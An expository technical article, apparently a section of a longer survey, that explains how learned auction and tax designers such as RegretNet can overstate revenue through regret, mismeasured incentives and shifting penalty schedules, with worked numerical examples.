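# Goodhart effects and objective drift in learned mechanism design

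## What a learned designer optimises in place of its goal

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that deals with writing rules for people who have private information and their own aims. In an auction, the standard case, the seller wants revenue, only the bidders know what the goods are worth to them, and the rules determine who gets what and how much each bidder pays. Tax schedules and payment schemes for workers pose the same kind of problem. For most of the field's history, economists found good rules by proof. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents to produce rules that score well on a numerical objective they choose.

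In learned mechanism design, the designer's goal depends on what strategic people will do under the finished rules. Those people are absent during training, so the training objective uses stand-ins for them. Optimising heavily for this objective may improve results with the stand-ins while leaving results with real people unchanged or making them worse.

### Values, bids and truthful reports

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the field to papers the economist Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973, which introduced the idea of a mechanism as a system for exchanging messages. In this general sense, a mechanism consists of a set of messages each participant can send and a function that maps everyone's messages to an outcome. In an auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome is who gets the goods and what each bidder pays.

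Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, introduced RegretNet, the model for most learned auctions since, and their notation will serve here. Suppose n bidders compete for m items. Bidder i attaches a value vᵢ(S) to each set S of items. The values are private, though the seller knows the probability distribution they come from. The bidder submits a bid bᵢ, which is a report of her values and need not be true. Given all the bids b, the auction awards her the items gᵢ(b) and charges her pᵢ(b). Her utility is what the items are worth to her less what she pays:

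uᵢ(vᵢ, b) = vᵢ(gᵢ(b)) − pᵢ(b)

Write b₋ᵢ for the bids of everyone else. The auction is incentive compatible, or strategyproof, if no bidder ever gains by a misreport, whatever the others report:

uᵢ(vᵢ, (vᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ, (bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) for every i, vᵢ, bᵢ and b₋ᵢ

Economists call this the dominant-strategy version. A weaker, Bayesian version requires only that bidding truthfully be best on average, given that the others are truthful and their values follow the known distribution. An auction is individually rational if a truthful bidder never ends up worse off than by staying out, that is, if uᵢ(vᵢ, (vᵢ, b₋ᵢ)) ≥ 0. The second-price auction of a single item is individually rational and truthful in the dominant-strategy sense. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so her bid affects whether she wins but not the price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so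 she gains nothing if she bids her full value and does better to bid less.

Regret measures how far an auction falls short of incentive compatibility. It is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed:

rgtᵢ(v) = max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ, (v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − uᵢ(vᵢ, (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))

Regret cannot be negative because the truthful report is one of the reports included in the maximum. Dütting and colleagues average regret over the distribution of values and treat zero average regret for every bidder as equivalent to incentive compatibility.

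The attention to truthful reports is justified by the revelation principle, which several economists established during the 1970s. It says that for any mechanism whose participants play strategically, some mechanism with truthful reports produces the same outcome. A seller therefore loses nothing by considering only incentive-compatible auctions. Revenue in these auctions is also easy to compute, by applying the payment rule to the true values and adding up the payments. Much of what follows depends on what happens to that calculation when an auction is not incentive-compatible.

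### What theory has solved

In 1981 Roger Myerson worked out how to auction a single item for the highest expected revenue. His method converts each bid into a "virtual value", the bidder's value less an allowance for their private information, and awards the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive. With one bidder whose value is uniform on [0,1], the method reduces to a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5. A price p sells with probability 1 − p, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

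Nothing comparable exists for several items. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) lists some oddities found in earlier work. The best auction may sell goods only in bundles, or sell lottery tickets for them, sometimes from a continuous range of lotteries, and the seller's best revenue can fall when buyers come to value the goods more. For years the only closed-form optimum with several bidders and several items was Andrew Yao's, published in 2017, for two items that each bidder values at one of two possible numbers. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (Mertzanidis and Terzoglou, 2025) extended Yao's result to any number of bidders and items under the Bayesian version of incentive compatibility, and Liu and colleagues have now done the same under the dominant-strategy version. They also prove that general exact solutions can go little further.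 Once the number of possible values may grow, computing the optimum is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a large class of combinatorial puzzles. This is true even for a single buyer and, as a separate result, even for two items.

The optimal auction is still unknown for two bidders and two items with all four values independent and uniform on [0,1], the smallest natural case outside the solved ones. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) proves that no incentive-compatible and individually rational auction earns more than 0.892 in this case. The best known auction with both properties earns about 0.876 and came from GemNet, a learned designer confined to incentive-compatible auctions.

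### Two kinds of learned designer

Automated mechanism design predates the use of neural networks for the task. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) dates it to 2002, when Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed solving mechanism design as an optimisation problem. For auctions, this meant a linear program with variables for every combination of values, which grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. Dütting and colleagues tried one with two bidders, three items and five value levels per item. It had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve.

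RegretNet replaces the table of combinations with a function, a neural network that takes all the bids as input. It outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item, along with a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. Each bidder's payment is her fraction multiplied by the reported value of her allocation. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than her allocation is worth, so individual rationality holds by construction. Training only encourages incentive compatibility, by adding a penalty for regret to an objective that otherwise rewards payments on sampled values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes replacing incentive constraints with differentiable surrogates as general practice in the field, and *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) lists eight later papers that refine the training or the architecture. The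 networks have also helped theorists. In *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025), a network's solutions to small cases suggested the form of an optimal mechanism for a buyer who wants only one item, and a conventional proof confirmed it for any number of items.

The other family consists of reinforcement-learning planners, which are usually applied to taxation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the standard two-level arrangement, in which simulated workers learn to maximise their own after-tax utility while a planner learns to choose the tax schedule that yields the highest social welfare. Training is unstable because each side learns in an environment that the other keeps changing. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the workers differ in their skill at building houses,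 and the planner resets the taxes every 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode without seeing those skills. Its objective is equality multiplied by productivity. *LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models for both the workers and the planner. Its planner starts from the United States federal tax brackets and revises them only after a simulated tax year in which the workers adapt. These objectives contain no regret term, and the planner learns about strategic behaviour only from the simulated workers.

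### A posted price with a surcharge

A small numerical example shows the problem. A single bidder has a value drawn uniformly from [0,1], and the designer sets one parameter, β, between 0.5 and 1. The bidder wins with any bid b of at least 0.5 and pays the larger of 0.5 and βb. At β = 0.5, this is Myerson's posted price. Raising β above 0.5 adds a surcharge to high bids.

Suppose β = 1 and the item is worth 0.9 to the bidder. If she bids 0.9 she pays 0.9. If she bids 0.5 she still wins, and pays 0.5. In general a truthful bidder overpays by βv − 0.5 whenever her value v exceeds 0.5/β, and that overpayment is exactly her regret. Its average over all values is

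∫ (βv − 0.5) dv, from v = 0.5/β to v = 1, which comes to β/2 + 0.125/β − 0.5

Reported revenue assumes the bidder tells the truth, and equals 0.25 plus that same quantity. Realised revenue is what the seller collects when the bidder reports whatever serves her best. She then bids 0.5 if the item is worth at least 0.5 to her and loses otherwise, so the seller collects 0.25 on average for any β.

| β | Expected regret | Reported revenue | Realised revenue |
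|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.0083 | 0.2583 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.0563 | 0.3063 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

At β = 1 the reported figure is half as high again as anything the seller will see. The entire apparent gain is regret.

### Three substitutions

In the surcharge example, the designer makes only one substitution, optimising reported revenue instead of realised revenue. This is harmless among incentive-compatible auctions, where the two are equal. RegretNet's training ranges over a broader class of auctions, which Dütting and colleagues count as an advantage, but in that class the two can differ. On the open case of two bidders and two items, Jiang and colleagues found that RegretNet's reported revenue was about 0.908, above the upper bound of 0.892 they had proved for truthful auctions. They also tested it on seven of Yao's solved cases, and in six its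 reported revenue exceeded the true optimum.

Subtracting the regret corrects the reported revenue in the table above, but it does not do so in general. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) trained a modified RegretNet to sell two items to one bidder with uniform values, a problem whose optimal revenue is known to be 0.549. The network's reported revenue was 0.593, and its certified regret, an upper bound computed by integer programming, averaged 0.019. Subtracting the regret leaves 0.574, which is still above the optimum. By the revelation principle, no rules can earn that much from a bidder who plays her best reply. The one-for-one exchange between regret and apparent revenue is therefore specific to the surcharge example, and a small regret can accompany a considerably larger overstatement of revenue.

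The designer also optimises estimated regret in place of true regret. Computing true regret requires finding the most a bidder could gain from any possible misreport. Training can only search for this maximum, usually by adjusting a trial bid step by step in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. A bidder could really make any gain the search finds, but a larger one may exist. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* that estimated regret lies between zero and true regret as long as the truthful report is among the candidates. For the one-bidder network just described, Curry and colleagues found an average regret of 0.014 by search, compared with the certified 0.019.

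An audit that underestimates regret makes a mechanism look more truthful than it is. *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) warns that its own audit gives only a lower bound on regret and does not prove truthfulness. This limits what can be concluded about the most lucrative mechanism in its comparison of revenue and welfare, which has a reported gain of $252,409 over a standard truthful benchmark and a measured regret of zero to seven decimal places. The audit would measure zero regret if the mechanism were truthful, but also if the search for profitable misreports got stuck.

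Finally, a learned designer optimises for simulated participants in place of real ones. The tax planners are the clearest example. Their simulated workers can gather materials and build houses but cannot move abroad or take payment in cash, so a planner trained on them will underestimate the harm of high taxes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that, in general, the ranking of tax schedules by welfare holds only if people have no responses outside the modelled set of actions. Auction networks also depend on a participant model, though a simpler one, in which a bidder's values come from the assumed distribution and the bidder either tells the truth or submits whatever misreport the search found.

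### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the looser version now in common use, a measure stops tracking the goal once somebody optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four ways this can happen, all of which occur in mechanism design.

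Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest proxy also favours a large error. A researcher who trains twenty auction networks and keeps the one with the highest revenue on a finite sample of bidders should expect it to earn less on fresh bidders from the same distribution. Dütting and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between revenue in the sample and revenue in the distribution, and another for regret. Both bounds shrink as the sample grows, but they cover only sampling error. Even with an infinite sample, the reported revenue under the surcharge at β = 1 would still be 0.375.

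In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Suppose simulated workers respond to income tax much as real people do at rates between 10 and 40 per cent, the range for which the modellers had data. A planner may then choose a rate of 70 per cent because the simulated workers keep working, although their behaviour at that rate is an extrapolation.

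Causal Goodhart comes from the designer's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant include the case where somebody sets the metric directly without changing anything the goal depends on, like a teacher who raises the grades. Increasing the parameter β is an example, because it raises the payments of an imaginary truthful bidder while those of a strategic bidder stay at 0.5.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims. An advertising platform that retrains its minimum prices on last month's bids gives advertisers a reason to bid low this month. The bids reflected advertisers' values fairly well until the platform began to rely on them. A seller who set β = 1, collected bids from strategic buyers and treated them as values would conclude that nobody values the item above 0.5.

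The boundaries between these forms are not sharp, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that they often occur together. The surcharge could be classed as adversarial, since the bidder's response makes reported revenue wrong. The classification is useful mainly for choosing a remedy, because a larger sample does not help against a bidder who lies.

### Objective drift

In a Goodhart effect, the designer hits its target but misses the goal, even though the target may not have changed. In objective drift, the target itself, which is the trade-off the designer is optimising, changes during training or retraining without anyone having decided to change it.

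The surcharge example can show the difference. Let the designer maximise reported revenue minus λ times regret, where the multiplier λ sets how much revenue the designer will give up to remove one unit of regret. Reported revenue here is 0.25 plus regret, so the score is

0.25 + (1 − λ) × regret

The best choice is the largest surcharge, β = 1, when λ is below 1, and the plain posted price when λ is above 1. If the training procedure raises λ from 0.9 to 1.1 partway through a run, the optimum jumps from one end of the range to the other. The designer is then solving a different problem. The jump is not a proxy failure, because regret in this calculation is exact. Retraining can have the same effect if a new run starts from last month's network but resets λ to its initial value.

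A Goodhart effect can arise even with λ fixed at 2 if the gain from misreporting is measured badly. Suppose the search for misreports tries only bids within 0.1 of the true value. At β = 1 it finds an average gain of 0.045, while the true figure is 0.125. The full surcharge then scores 0.375 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.285, which is higher than the posted price's 0.25, so the designer chooses the wrong auction.

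A log of λ, the weight on the regret penalty, will reveal objective drift during training. It will not reveal that the search is missing profitable misreports, which only a better search or real bidders would expose. The two faults can also occur together. If the training procedure raises λ in proportion to the regret it has found, a search that misses profitable misreports also keeps the penalty too low.

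## How the trade-off between revenue and regret shifts during training

RegretNet raises its multipliers thousands of times in a single run, so a change like the one from λ = 0.9 to λ = 1.1, which replaced one surcharge auction with another, is routine. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 and is well regarded in constrained optimization. But the resulting auction depends on how fast the multipliers rise and when training stops, neither of which is part of the seller's optimization problem.

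### The training loop

Dütting and colleagues train the network on 640,000 sampled profiles, in batches of 128. Each profile lists each bidder's value for each item. For each batch, the procedure first searches for profitable misreports by giving every bidder in every profile a trial misreport and improving it with 25 steps of gradient ascent on her utility. It then averages the estimated regret over the batch to get one figure r̂ᵢ for each bidder i.

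The next step combines revenue and regret into a loss, the number that training tries to lower:

loss = −(reported revenue) + Σᵢ λᵢ r̂ᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ r̂ᵢ)²

Each bidder has her own multiplier λᵢ, and a second weight, ρ, applies to the square of the total regret. (Some later papers square each bidder's regret separately, which is equivalent when there is only one bidder.) The optimiser then holds the misreports fixed and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

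The loss itself changes as training goes on. Every 100 batches the procedure raises each multiplier by ρ times the regret it has just estimated:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρ r̂ᵢ

The training algorithm also adds a constant c to ρ every two passes through the data. A run of the maximum length, 80 passes, takes 400,000 one-batch steps and changes every λᵢ about 4,000 times and ρ about 40 times.

With one bidder, a small increase in regret raises the loss by λ + ρ × regret per unit, which is the weight on regret relative to reported revenue. For the auction with one bidder and two items, λ started at 5, ρ started at 1, and c was 50. Suppose the search kept finding a regret of 0.01. The first hundred updates would add 1 to λ. By then ρ would have risen from 1 to 51, so the next hundred would add 51. The weight on regret would be about 5 at step 100, 6 at step 10,000 and 58 at step 20,000. In a real run, regret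 falls as its weight rises, which slows the rise, but the loss late in training still measures something different from the loss near the start.

This makes it impossible to rank two checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) by their losses. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, compare one mechanism with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 to another with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01. With ρ = 1, the first has the lower loss when λ = 0.1, and the second does when λ = 10. The order switches at a λ just under 1, and λ may cross that value unnoticed during training.

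### The surcharge auction with a rising multiplier

In the surcharge auction, as β goes from 0.5 (the plain posted price) to 1 (the full surcharge), regret r takes every value from 0 to 0.125, and reported revenue is 0.25 + r. Fix ρ at 4, start λ at 0, and suppose that training finds the exact minimum of the loss between updates. The loss is

−(0.25 + r) + λr + 2r²

and it is lowest at r = (1 − λ)/4, or at r = 0.125 if the formula gives more than that. At λ = 0 the formula gives 0.25, which is out of range, so the best auction has the full surcharge. The update then adds 4 × 0.125 = 0.5 to λ. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives exactly 0.125, so the full surcharge is still best, and the next update takes λ to 1. There the best regret is zero, which means the plain posted price, and λ stops moving because there is no regret left to add.

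| λ | Best β | Regret | Reported revenue | Realised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The seller's actual revenue is the same in every row, but the reported revenue falls by a third at the last update. Someone who watched only the reported figure might well go back to the earlier checkpoint.

The loss of the full-surcharge auction is −0.344 at λ = 0, −0.281 at λ = 0.5 and −0.219 at λ = 1, while the loss of the posted price is −0.25 throughout. The surcharge therefore has the lower loss until the second update and the higher loss afterwards, although neither auction has changed. If training stops after one update, the seller gets the surcharge, and if it stops after two, she gets the posted price. The stopping time is therefore as much a part of the objective as λ, although papers usually list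 it with computing details such as the batch size.

RegretNet's training follows a similar course. For one bidder and two items with uniform values, where the best truthful auction earns 0.55, Rahme and colleagues found that RegretNet overstated revenue early in training, when regret was higher. Dütting and colleagues had already described the same tendency in their training curves, where the initial iterations emphasized revenue and later ones emphasized regret. They consider this an advantage because the method adjusts the multiplier automatically.

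### Trade-offs that a weighted sum skips

Although the squared term is small in this example, it lets λ select an intermediate auction. Without it, the best auction jumps from the full surcharge to the posted price as λ passes 1, and all values of β tie at λ = 1, so no λ selects, for example, the auction with regret 0.0625 and reported revenue 0.3125. With the squared term and ρ = 4, λ = 0.75 selects that auction, which has β of about 0.82.

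A plot of every available auction, with regret on the horizontal axis and reported revenue on the vertical axis, shows why the jump happens. The upper edge of the points is called the frontier. Maximising revenue minus λ times regret is equivalent to sliding a straight line of slope λ upwards until it is about to leave the points behind. If the frontier bulges upwards, the sliding line last touches it at a single point, which moves smoothly along the frontier as λ changes. The frontier of the surcharge auction is a straight line of slope 1, so the sliding line last touches it at one end or the other, or along its whole length if λ = 1. If a frontier sags between its ends, the sliding line last touches it only at the ends, and no value of λ selects an auction in between.

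Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example of a sagging frontier as part of a case against fixed penalty weights in deep learning. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.6, the answer is the x at which sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. For any c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is well within the limit but cos x has its worst possible value. The problem's Lagrange multiplier is 0.75, but setting c to 0.75 does not help, because the correct answer then gives a penalised value of 1.25, the highest anywhere in the range.

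Auctions are less exposed to this problem than most applications of deep learning, because a seller can toss a coin between two auctions. The reported revenue of the coin toss is the average of the two revenues, and its regret is at most the average of the two regrets, because a bidder who must choose one misreport before the toss cannot gain more than if she could choose a separate misreport for each auction. The frontier across all possible auctions therefore never sags, though it can still have straight stretches, as in the surcharge example. The frontier for a particular network can still sag, because the network may be unable to represent a coin toss between two of its auctions.

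### Swapping the schedules

A RegretNet schedule consists of five numbers: the starting values of λ and ρ, the constant c, and the number of steps between changes to each weight. Dütting and colleagues varied these numbers between auctions. Rahme (2022) lists three of their schedules in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*.

| | 1 bidder, 2 items | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5 bidders, 10 items |
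|---|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Starting ρ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Added to ρ each time (c) | 50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Steps between changes to λ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps between changes to ρ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Over 400,000 steps, these schedules would take ρ to roughly 2,000, 40 and 1. To test how much the choice of schedule matters, Rahme and colleagues trained each of the three auctions with all three schedules, always with independent values uniform on [0,1]. The next table gives the reported revenue, with average regret per bidder in brackets.

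| Auction | Schedule for 1 bidder, 2 items | Schedule for 3 bidders, 10 items | Schedule for 5 bidders, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.552 (0.0001) | 0.573 (0.0012) | 0.332 (0.0179) |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 4.825 (0.0007) | 5.527 (0.0017) | 5.880 (0.0047) |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 4.768 (0.0006) | 5.424 (0.0033) | 6.749 (0.0047) |

With the schedule tuned for the smallest auction, the largest one earns 4.768 instead of 6.749, a loss of 29 per cent. Its regret is also much lower, but it is far below the frontier rather than at a more cautious point on it. A seller can instead auction each item separately by Myerson's method, which here is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5. This is exactly truthful, and by Myerson's formula it earns 0.50, 5.31 and 6.72 in the three settings. In the largest auction, it therefore earns more than the learned auction, with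 no regret. The penalty probably became so steep so early that training drove regret down before it had found a good way to allocate the items. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) warn in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* that if the limit on regret is too tight at the start, the network may get stuck at an auction with low revenue and no regret.

The reverse swap is harder to explain. When the smallest auction is trained with the schedule for the largest, its reported revenue is 0.332, compared with 0.552 under its own schedule, and its regret is 0.0179 instead of 0.0001. Two posted prices of 0.5 would earn more. A penalty that is merely too weak should make reported revenue too high, as in the surcharge example. Rahme and colleagues do not say why it came out low.

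In two other cells of the table, the schedule does seem to have moved the auction along the frontier towards higher regret. The smallest auction's reported revenue under the middle schedule is 0.573, which is more than any truthful auction can earn. The three-bidder auction's reported revenue rises from 5.527 to 5.880 under the five-bidder schedule, while its regret nearly triples. A researcher who tried all three schedules and kept the highest reported revenue for each auction would choose both of these results.

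The best run for the largest auction had reported revenue of 6.749, only 0.03 more than separate sales earn with no regret. Its regret, summed over the five bidders, was about 0.024. Because even a small regret can substantially inflate reported revenue, this run does not establish that the learned auction would earn more than ten separate auctions.

Schedules do not transfer partly because the effect of ρ depends on the units of value. If a seller restates every value in cents instead of dollars, revenue and regret both become 100 times larger, but the squared regret term becomes 10,000 times larger. To keep the same trade-off, λ can stay the same, but ρ must be divided by 100. The largest auction takes in about twelve times as much as the smallest, so the same ρ has a very different effect in the two.

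The experiment is limited as evidence because it reports one figure per cell, without showing how much results vary between runs, and because Rahme and colleagues were proposing a rival method, a loss whose weights do not change over time. But their results with the matching schedules are close to those Dütting and colleagues had published (0.554, 5.541 and 6.778), so a faulty copy of RegretNet is unlikely to explain the experiment's results. Ivanov and colleagues cite the experiment and add that raising any of the starting λ, the starting ρ or the increment c makes the final auction more truthful, but by an amount nobody can predict. They would rather have the designer state an acceptable regret directly.

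### Why the multipliers rise

A good defence of this shifting trade-off is that the seller's problem, as Dütting and colleagues write it, stays the same throughout training: maximise revenue subject to zero regret. On this view, λ is a working variable. It rises until the best auction for the loss also solves the constrained problem, and then stays constant, as it did at 1 in the surcharge example. Checkpoints from halfway through training are therefore intermediate results of an unfinished calculation.

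The method is also standard. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes minimising the loss over the network's weights while maximising it over the multipliers as the usual scheme for deep learning with constraints, and lists the squared penalty as a way to stabilise it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend adjustable multipliers over fixed penalties and exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism, so their paper supports RegretNet's approach more than it opposes it. They object to fixed penalties partly because tuning them takes repeated training. With a fixed penalty, an experimenter had to train a network seven times to get close enough to a target of at least 50 per cent sparsity, while a constrained method could do it in one run.

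The final results also support the defence. In five one-bidder auctions with known solutions, Dütting and colleagues reported estimated regret below 0.001 and revenue within about 1 per cent of the optimum. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, they reported revenue of 0.878, against 0.862 for the best earlier truthful design in their comparison, and argued that so little regret was unlikely to explain the difference. They were largely right, since GemNet's truthful auction earns almost as much. But Jiang and colleagues reported about 0.908 for the RegretNet they trained on the same problem, which is more than any truthful auction can earn. A different schedule or stopping time could produce a gap this large between the two RegretNet results, but so could other differences between the runs.

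Ramirez and colleagues go further, claiming that the speed at which an adjustable multiplier changes affects how well training solves the problem but not which problem it solves. They tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. The adjustable multiplier met this target at speeds that differed by orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight from the same set of values did. The schedule-swapping experiment is hard to reconcile with this insensitivity to speed. Regret differs from most constraints in ways that may explain the discrepancy.

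### Multipliers that do not settle

In most constrained problems, a multiplier can fall as well as rise. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), for example, each multiplier increases while the model violates its constraint, and decreases or stays the same once the model satisfies it. The weakness of this method is that training can oscillate. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe training runs that repeatedly break the constraint, overcorrect and break it again.

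The surcharge auction can also oscillate when the seller tolerates some regret, for example 0.0625. In this version the objective has no squared term, λ starts at 0.1, and after each round λ changes by 4 times the regret minus the target, 4 × (regret − 0.0625). The full surcharge is best at first, so λ climbs to 0.35, 0.6, 0.85 and 1.1. At 1.1 the posted price is best and regret is below the target, so λ drops to 0.85, where the full surcharge is best again. From then on λ alternates between 0.85 and 1.1 indefinitely. Regret averages exactly 0.0625 over this cycle, but the auction in any single round has either more or less regret than that.

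Adding the penalty 2(r − 0.0625)² fixes the problem. λ again climbs to 0.85, but the best regret at that value is now 0.1. The next update takes λ to 1 and regret to 0.0625, and both then stay constant. This agrees with Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's general theory, in which a large enough squared term makes the loss curve upwards around the solution, so that training can settle there.

Many practitioners use another remedy, PI control, which adjusts a multiplier according to both the size of the violation and whether it is growing or shrinking. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that this is equivalent to the squared penalty as long as the network takes a single gradient step per multiplier update. For cases with several steps, they recommend the explicit squared term. RegretNet takes a hundred steps per update and already includes that term.

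They also point out that a large coefficient damps the oscillations but can make the loss very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows training. The classical method often limits this by increasing the coefficient only when the violation has not shrunk enough since the last check. RegretNet increases ρ on a fixed schedule, whether or not regret has fallen. Dütting and colleagues mention numerical trouble at very large ρ and report good results with small values, although the schedule for their smallest auction would raise ρ to about 2,000 by the end of a full run.

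In RegretNet, λ never decreases as long as the search includes the truthful bid among its candidates, because the target for regret is zero and estimated regret cannot then be negative. λ therefore doesn't oscillate, but it also can't come back down after an overshoot, and it keeps growing while any estimated regret remains. With ρ at 2,000 and an estimated regret of 0.0001, each update adds 0.2 to λ. At one update every 100 steps, another 10,000 steps add 20.

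λ may have no finite value at which it could settle. The convergence results of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien apply to solutions where, roughly speaking, the constraint changes in proportion to a small change in the weights. Regret cannot fall below zero, so if it varies smoothly with the network's weights, its slope must be zero at a truthful auction. A small change to the weights can then raise reported revenue in proportion to the change while raising regret only in proportion to its square. For any fixed λ, a small enough change of this kind lowers the loss. The squared penalty does not prevent this, because it is even smaller near zero regret. However, regret is a maximum over many possible misreports, so it may have sharp corners instead, in which case a finite λ could be enough.

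Measurements on the auction with one bidder and two items suggest that the revenue gained per unit of regret rises steeply as regret approaches zero. The network that Curry, Goldstein and colleagues certified overstated the optimal revenue of 0.549 by 0.044 with a regret of 0.019, or about 2.3 units of revenue per unit of regret. The revenue of 0.573 in the swapping experiment overstated the optimum by 0.024 with a regret of 0.0012, or about 20 units per unit of regret. The second regret comes from a search that may have missed some profitable lies, so 20 is probably too high, but the search would have to be very poor to explain the whole difference. A starting λ of 5 lies between the two ratios, so it is high enough to discourage large regrets but too low to remove small ones. How much regret remains therefore depends on how far λ rises before training ends.

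Each λᵢ also applies only to a bidder's average regret, regardless of how that regret is spread over her possible values. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* recounts a similar finding from 2020 that, for classifiers with many constraints, training enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one when the model that supplies the multipliers is too simple. A single number per bidder is the simplest such model. Under the full surcharge, average regret is 0.125, but a bidder who values the item at 1 can gain 0.5 by lying and one who values it below 0.5 can gain nothing. This would not matter if average regret were exactly zero, because no bidder would then have more than a negligible chance of gaining. But training stops at small positive averages, where a few bidders may still be able to gain a lot.

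Ramirez and colleagues raise another objection to fixed penalties that also applies to RegretNet, even though its multipliers change during training. Outsiders can check whether a stated limit is met, and anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. RegretNet states a limit of zero regret, but its trained auctions only come close to it, so the remaining regret results from the schedule and the stopping time. A researcher who switched the three-bidder auction to the five-bidder schedule would nearly triple its regret, and the only trace in the published paper might be a different row of training settings.

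## Choosing a trade-off that stays fixed

With RegretNet's schedule, a seller learns how much regret she has accepted only when training ends. Later researchers have tried to settle this before training. Rahme and colleagues wrote a loss with no weights to adjust, and Ivanov and colleagues asked the designer to state the largest acceptable regret. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2025), in *Advancing Differentiable Economics*, made the weights on revenue and regret add up to one.

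### What an untruthful auction is worth

Rahme and colleagues derive their loss from a method for turning an untruthful one-bidder auction into a truthful one. They take the method from a 2005 paper by Maria-Florina Balcan and co-authors and credit the idea to Noam Nisan.

Suppose the auction has average reported revenue P and average regret R. It works like a menu that lists an allocation and a price p(v′) for each possible report v′. The seller cuts every price by a fraction ε and then gives the bidder the entry that is best for the values she reports. Lying no longer helps her, because a truthful report gets her the best entry.

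The seller loses the discount, and she may lose more if the bidder now gets a cheaper entry than before. But this second loss has a limit. Suppose a bidder with value v moves from entry v to entry v′. At the old prices, the move would have gained her at most her regret, r(v). At the new prices it leaves her no worse off, and the discounts are the only difference. Therefore r(v) + εp(v′) must be at least εp(v), which gives

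p(v′) ≥ p(v) − r(v)/ε

On average, then, the new auction earns at least (1 − ε)(P − R/ε). A large ε gives away revenue, while a small one lets the bidder move to much cheaper entries. The best choice is ε = √(R/P), which guarantees revenue of

(√P − √R)²

This gives a single measure for comparing auctions with different amounts of regret. An auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 scores 0.746, and one with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 scores 0.81, so the second is better. Under RegretNet's loss, the ranking depends on λ.

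Rahme and colleagues therefore train their network, ALGnet, to minimise −(√P − √R). In practice they add R to this loss, which speeds up training and favours low regret slightly more. The formula stays fixed throughout training, and for one bidder the best truthful auction minimises it. This is because the repaired auction is truthful, so (√P − √R)² can never exceed the revenue of the best truthful auction, and the best truthful auction reaches that bound.

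Although the formula −(√P − √R) is fixed, the revenue needed to justify more regret rises as regret falls. A small increase in regret R is worth accepting only if it raises revenue P by at least √(P/R) times as much. With revenue at 0.55, that ratio is about 7 when regret is 0.01 and about 74 when regret is 0.0001. This can remove the last bit of regret, which a fixed multiplier may leave. Even where regret grows only with the square of a small change in the network, its square root grows in proportion to the change, so it can offset a proportional gain in revenue.

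The surcharge auction shows how cautious the yardstick is.

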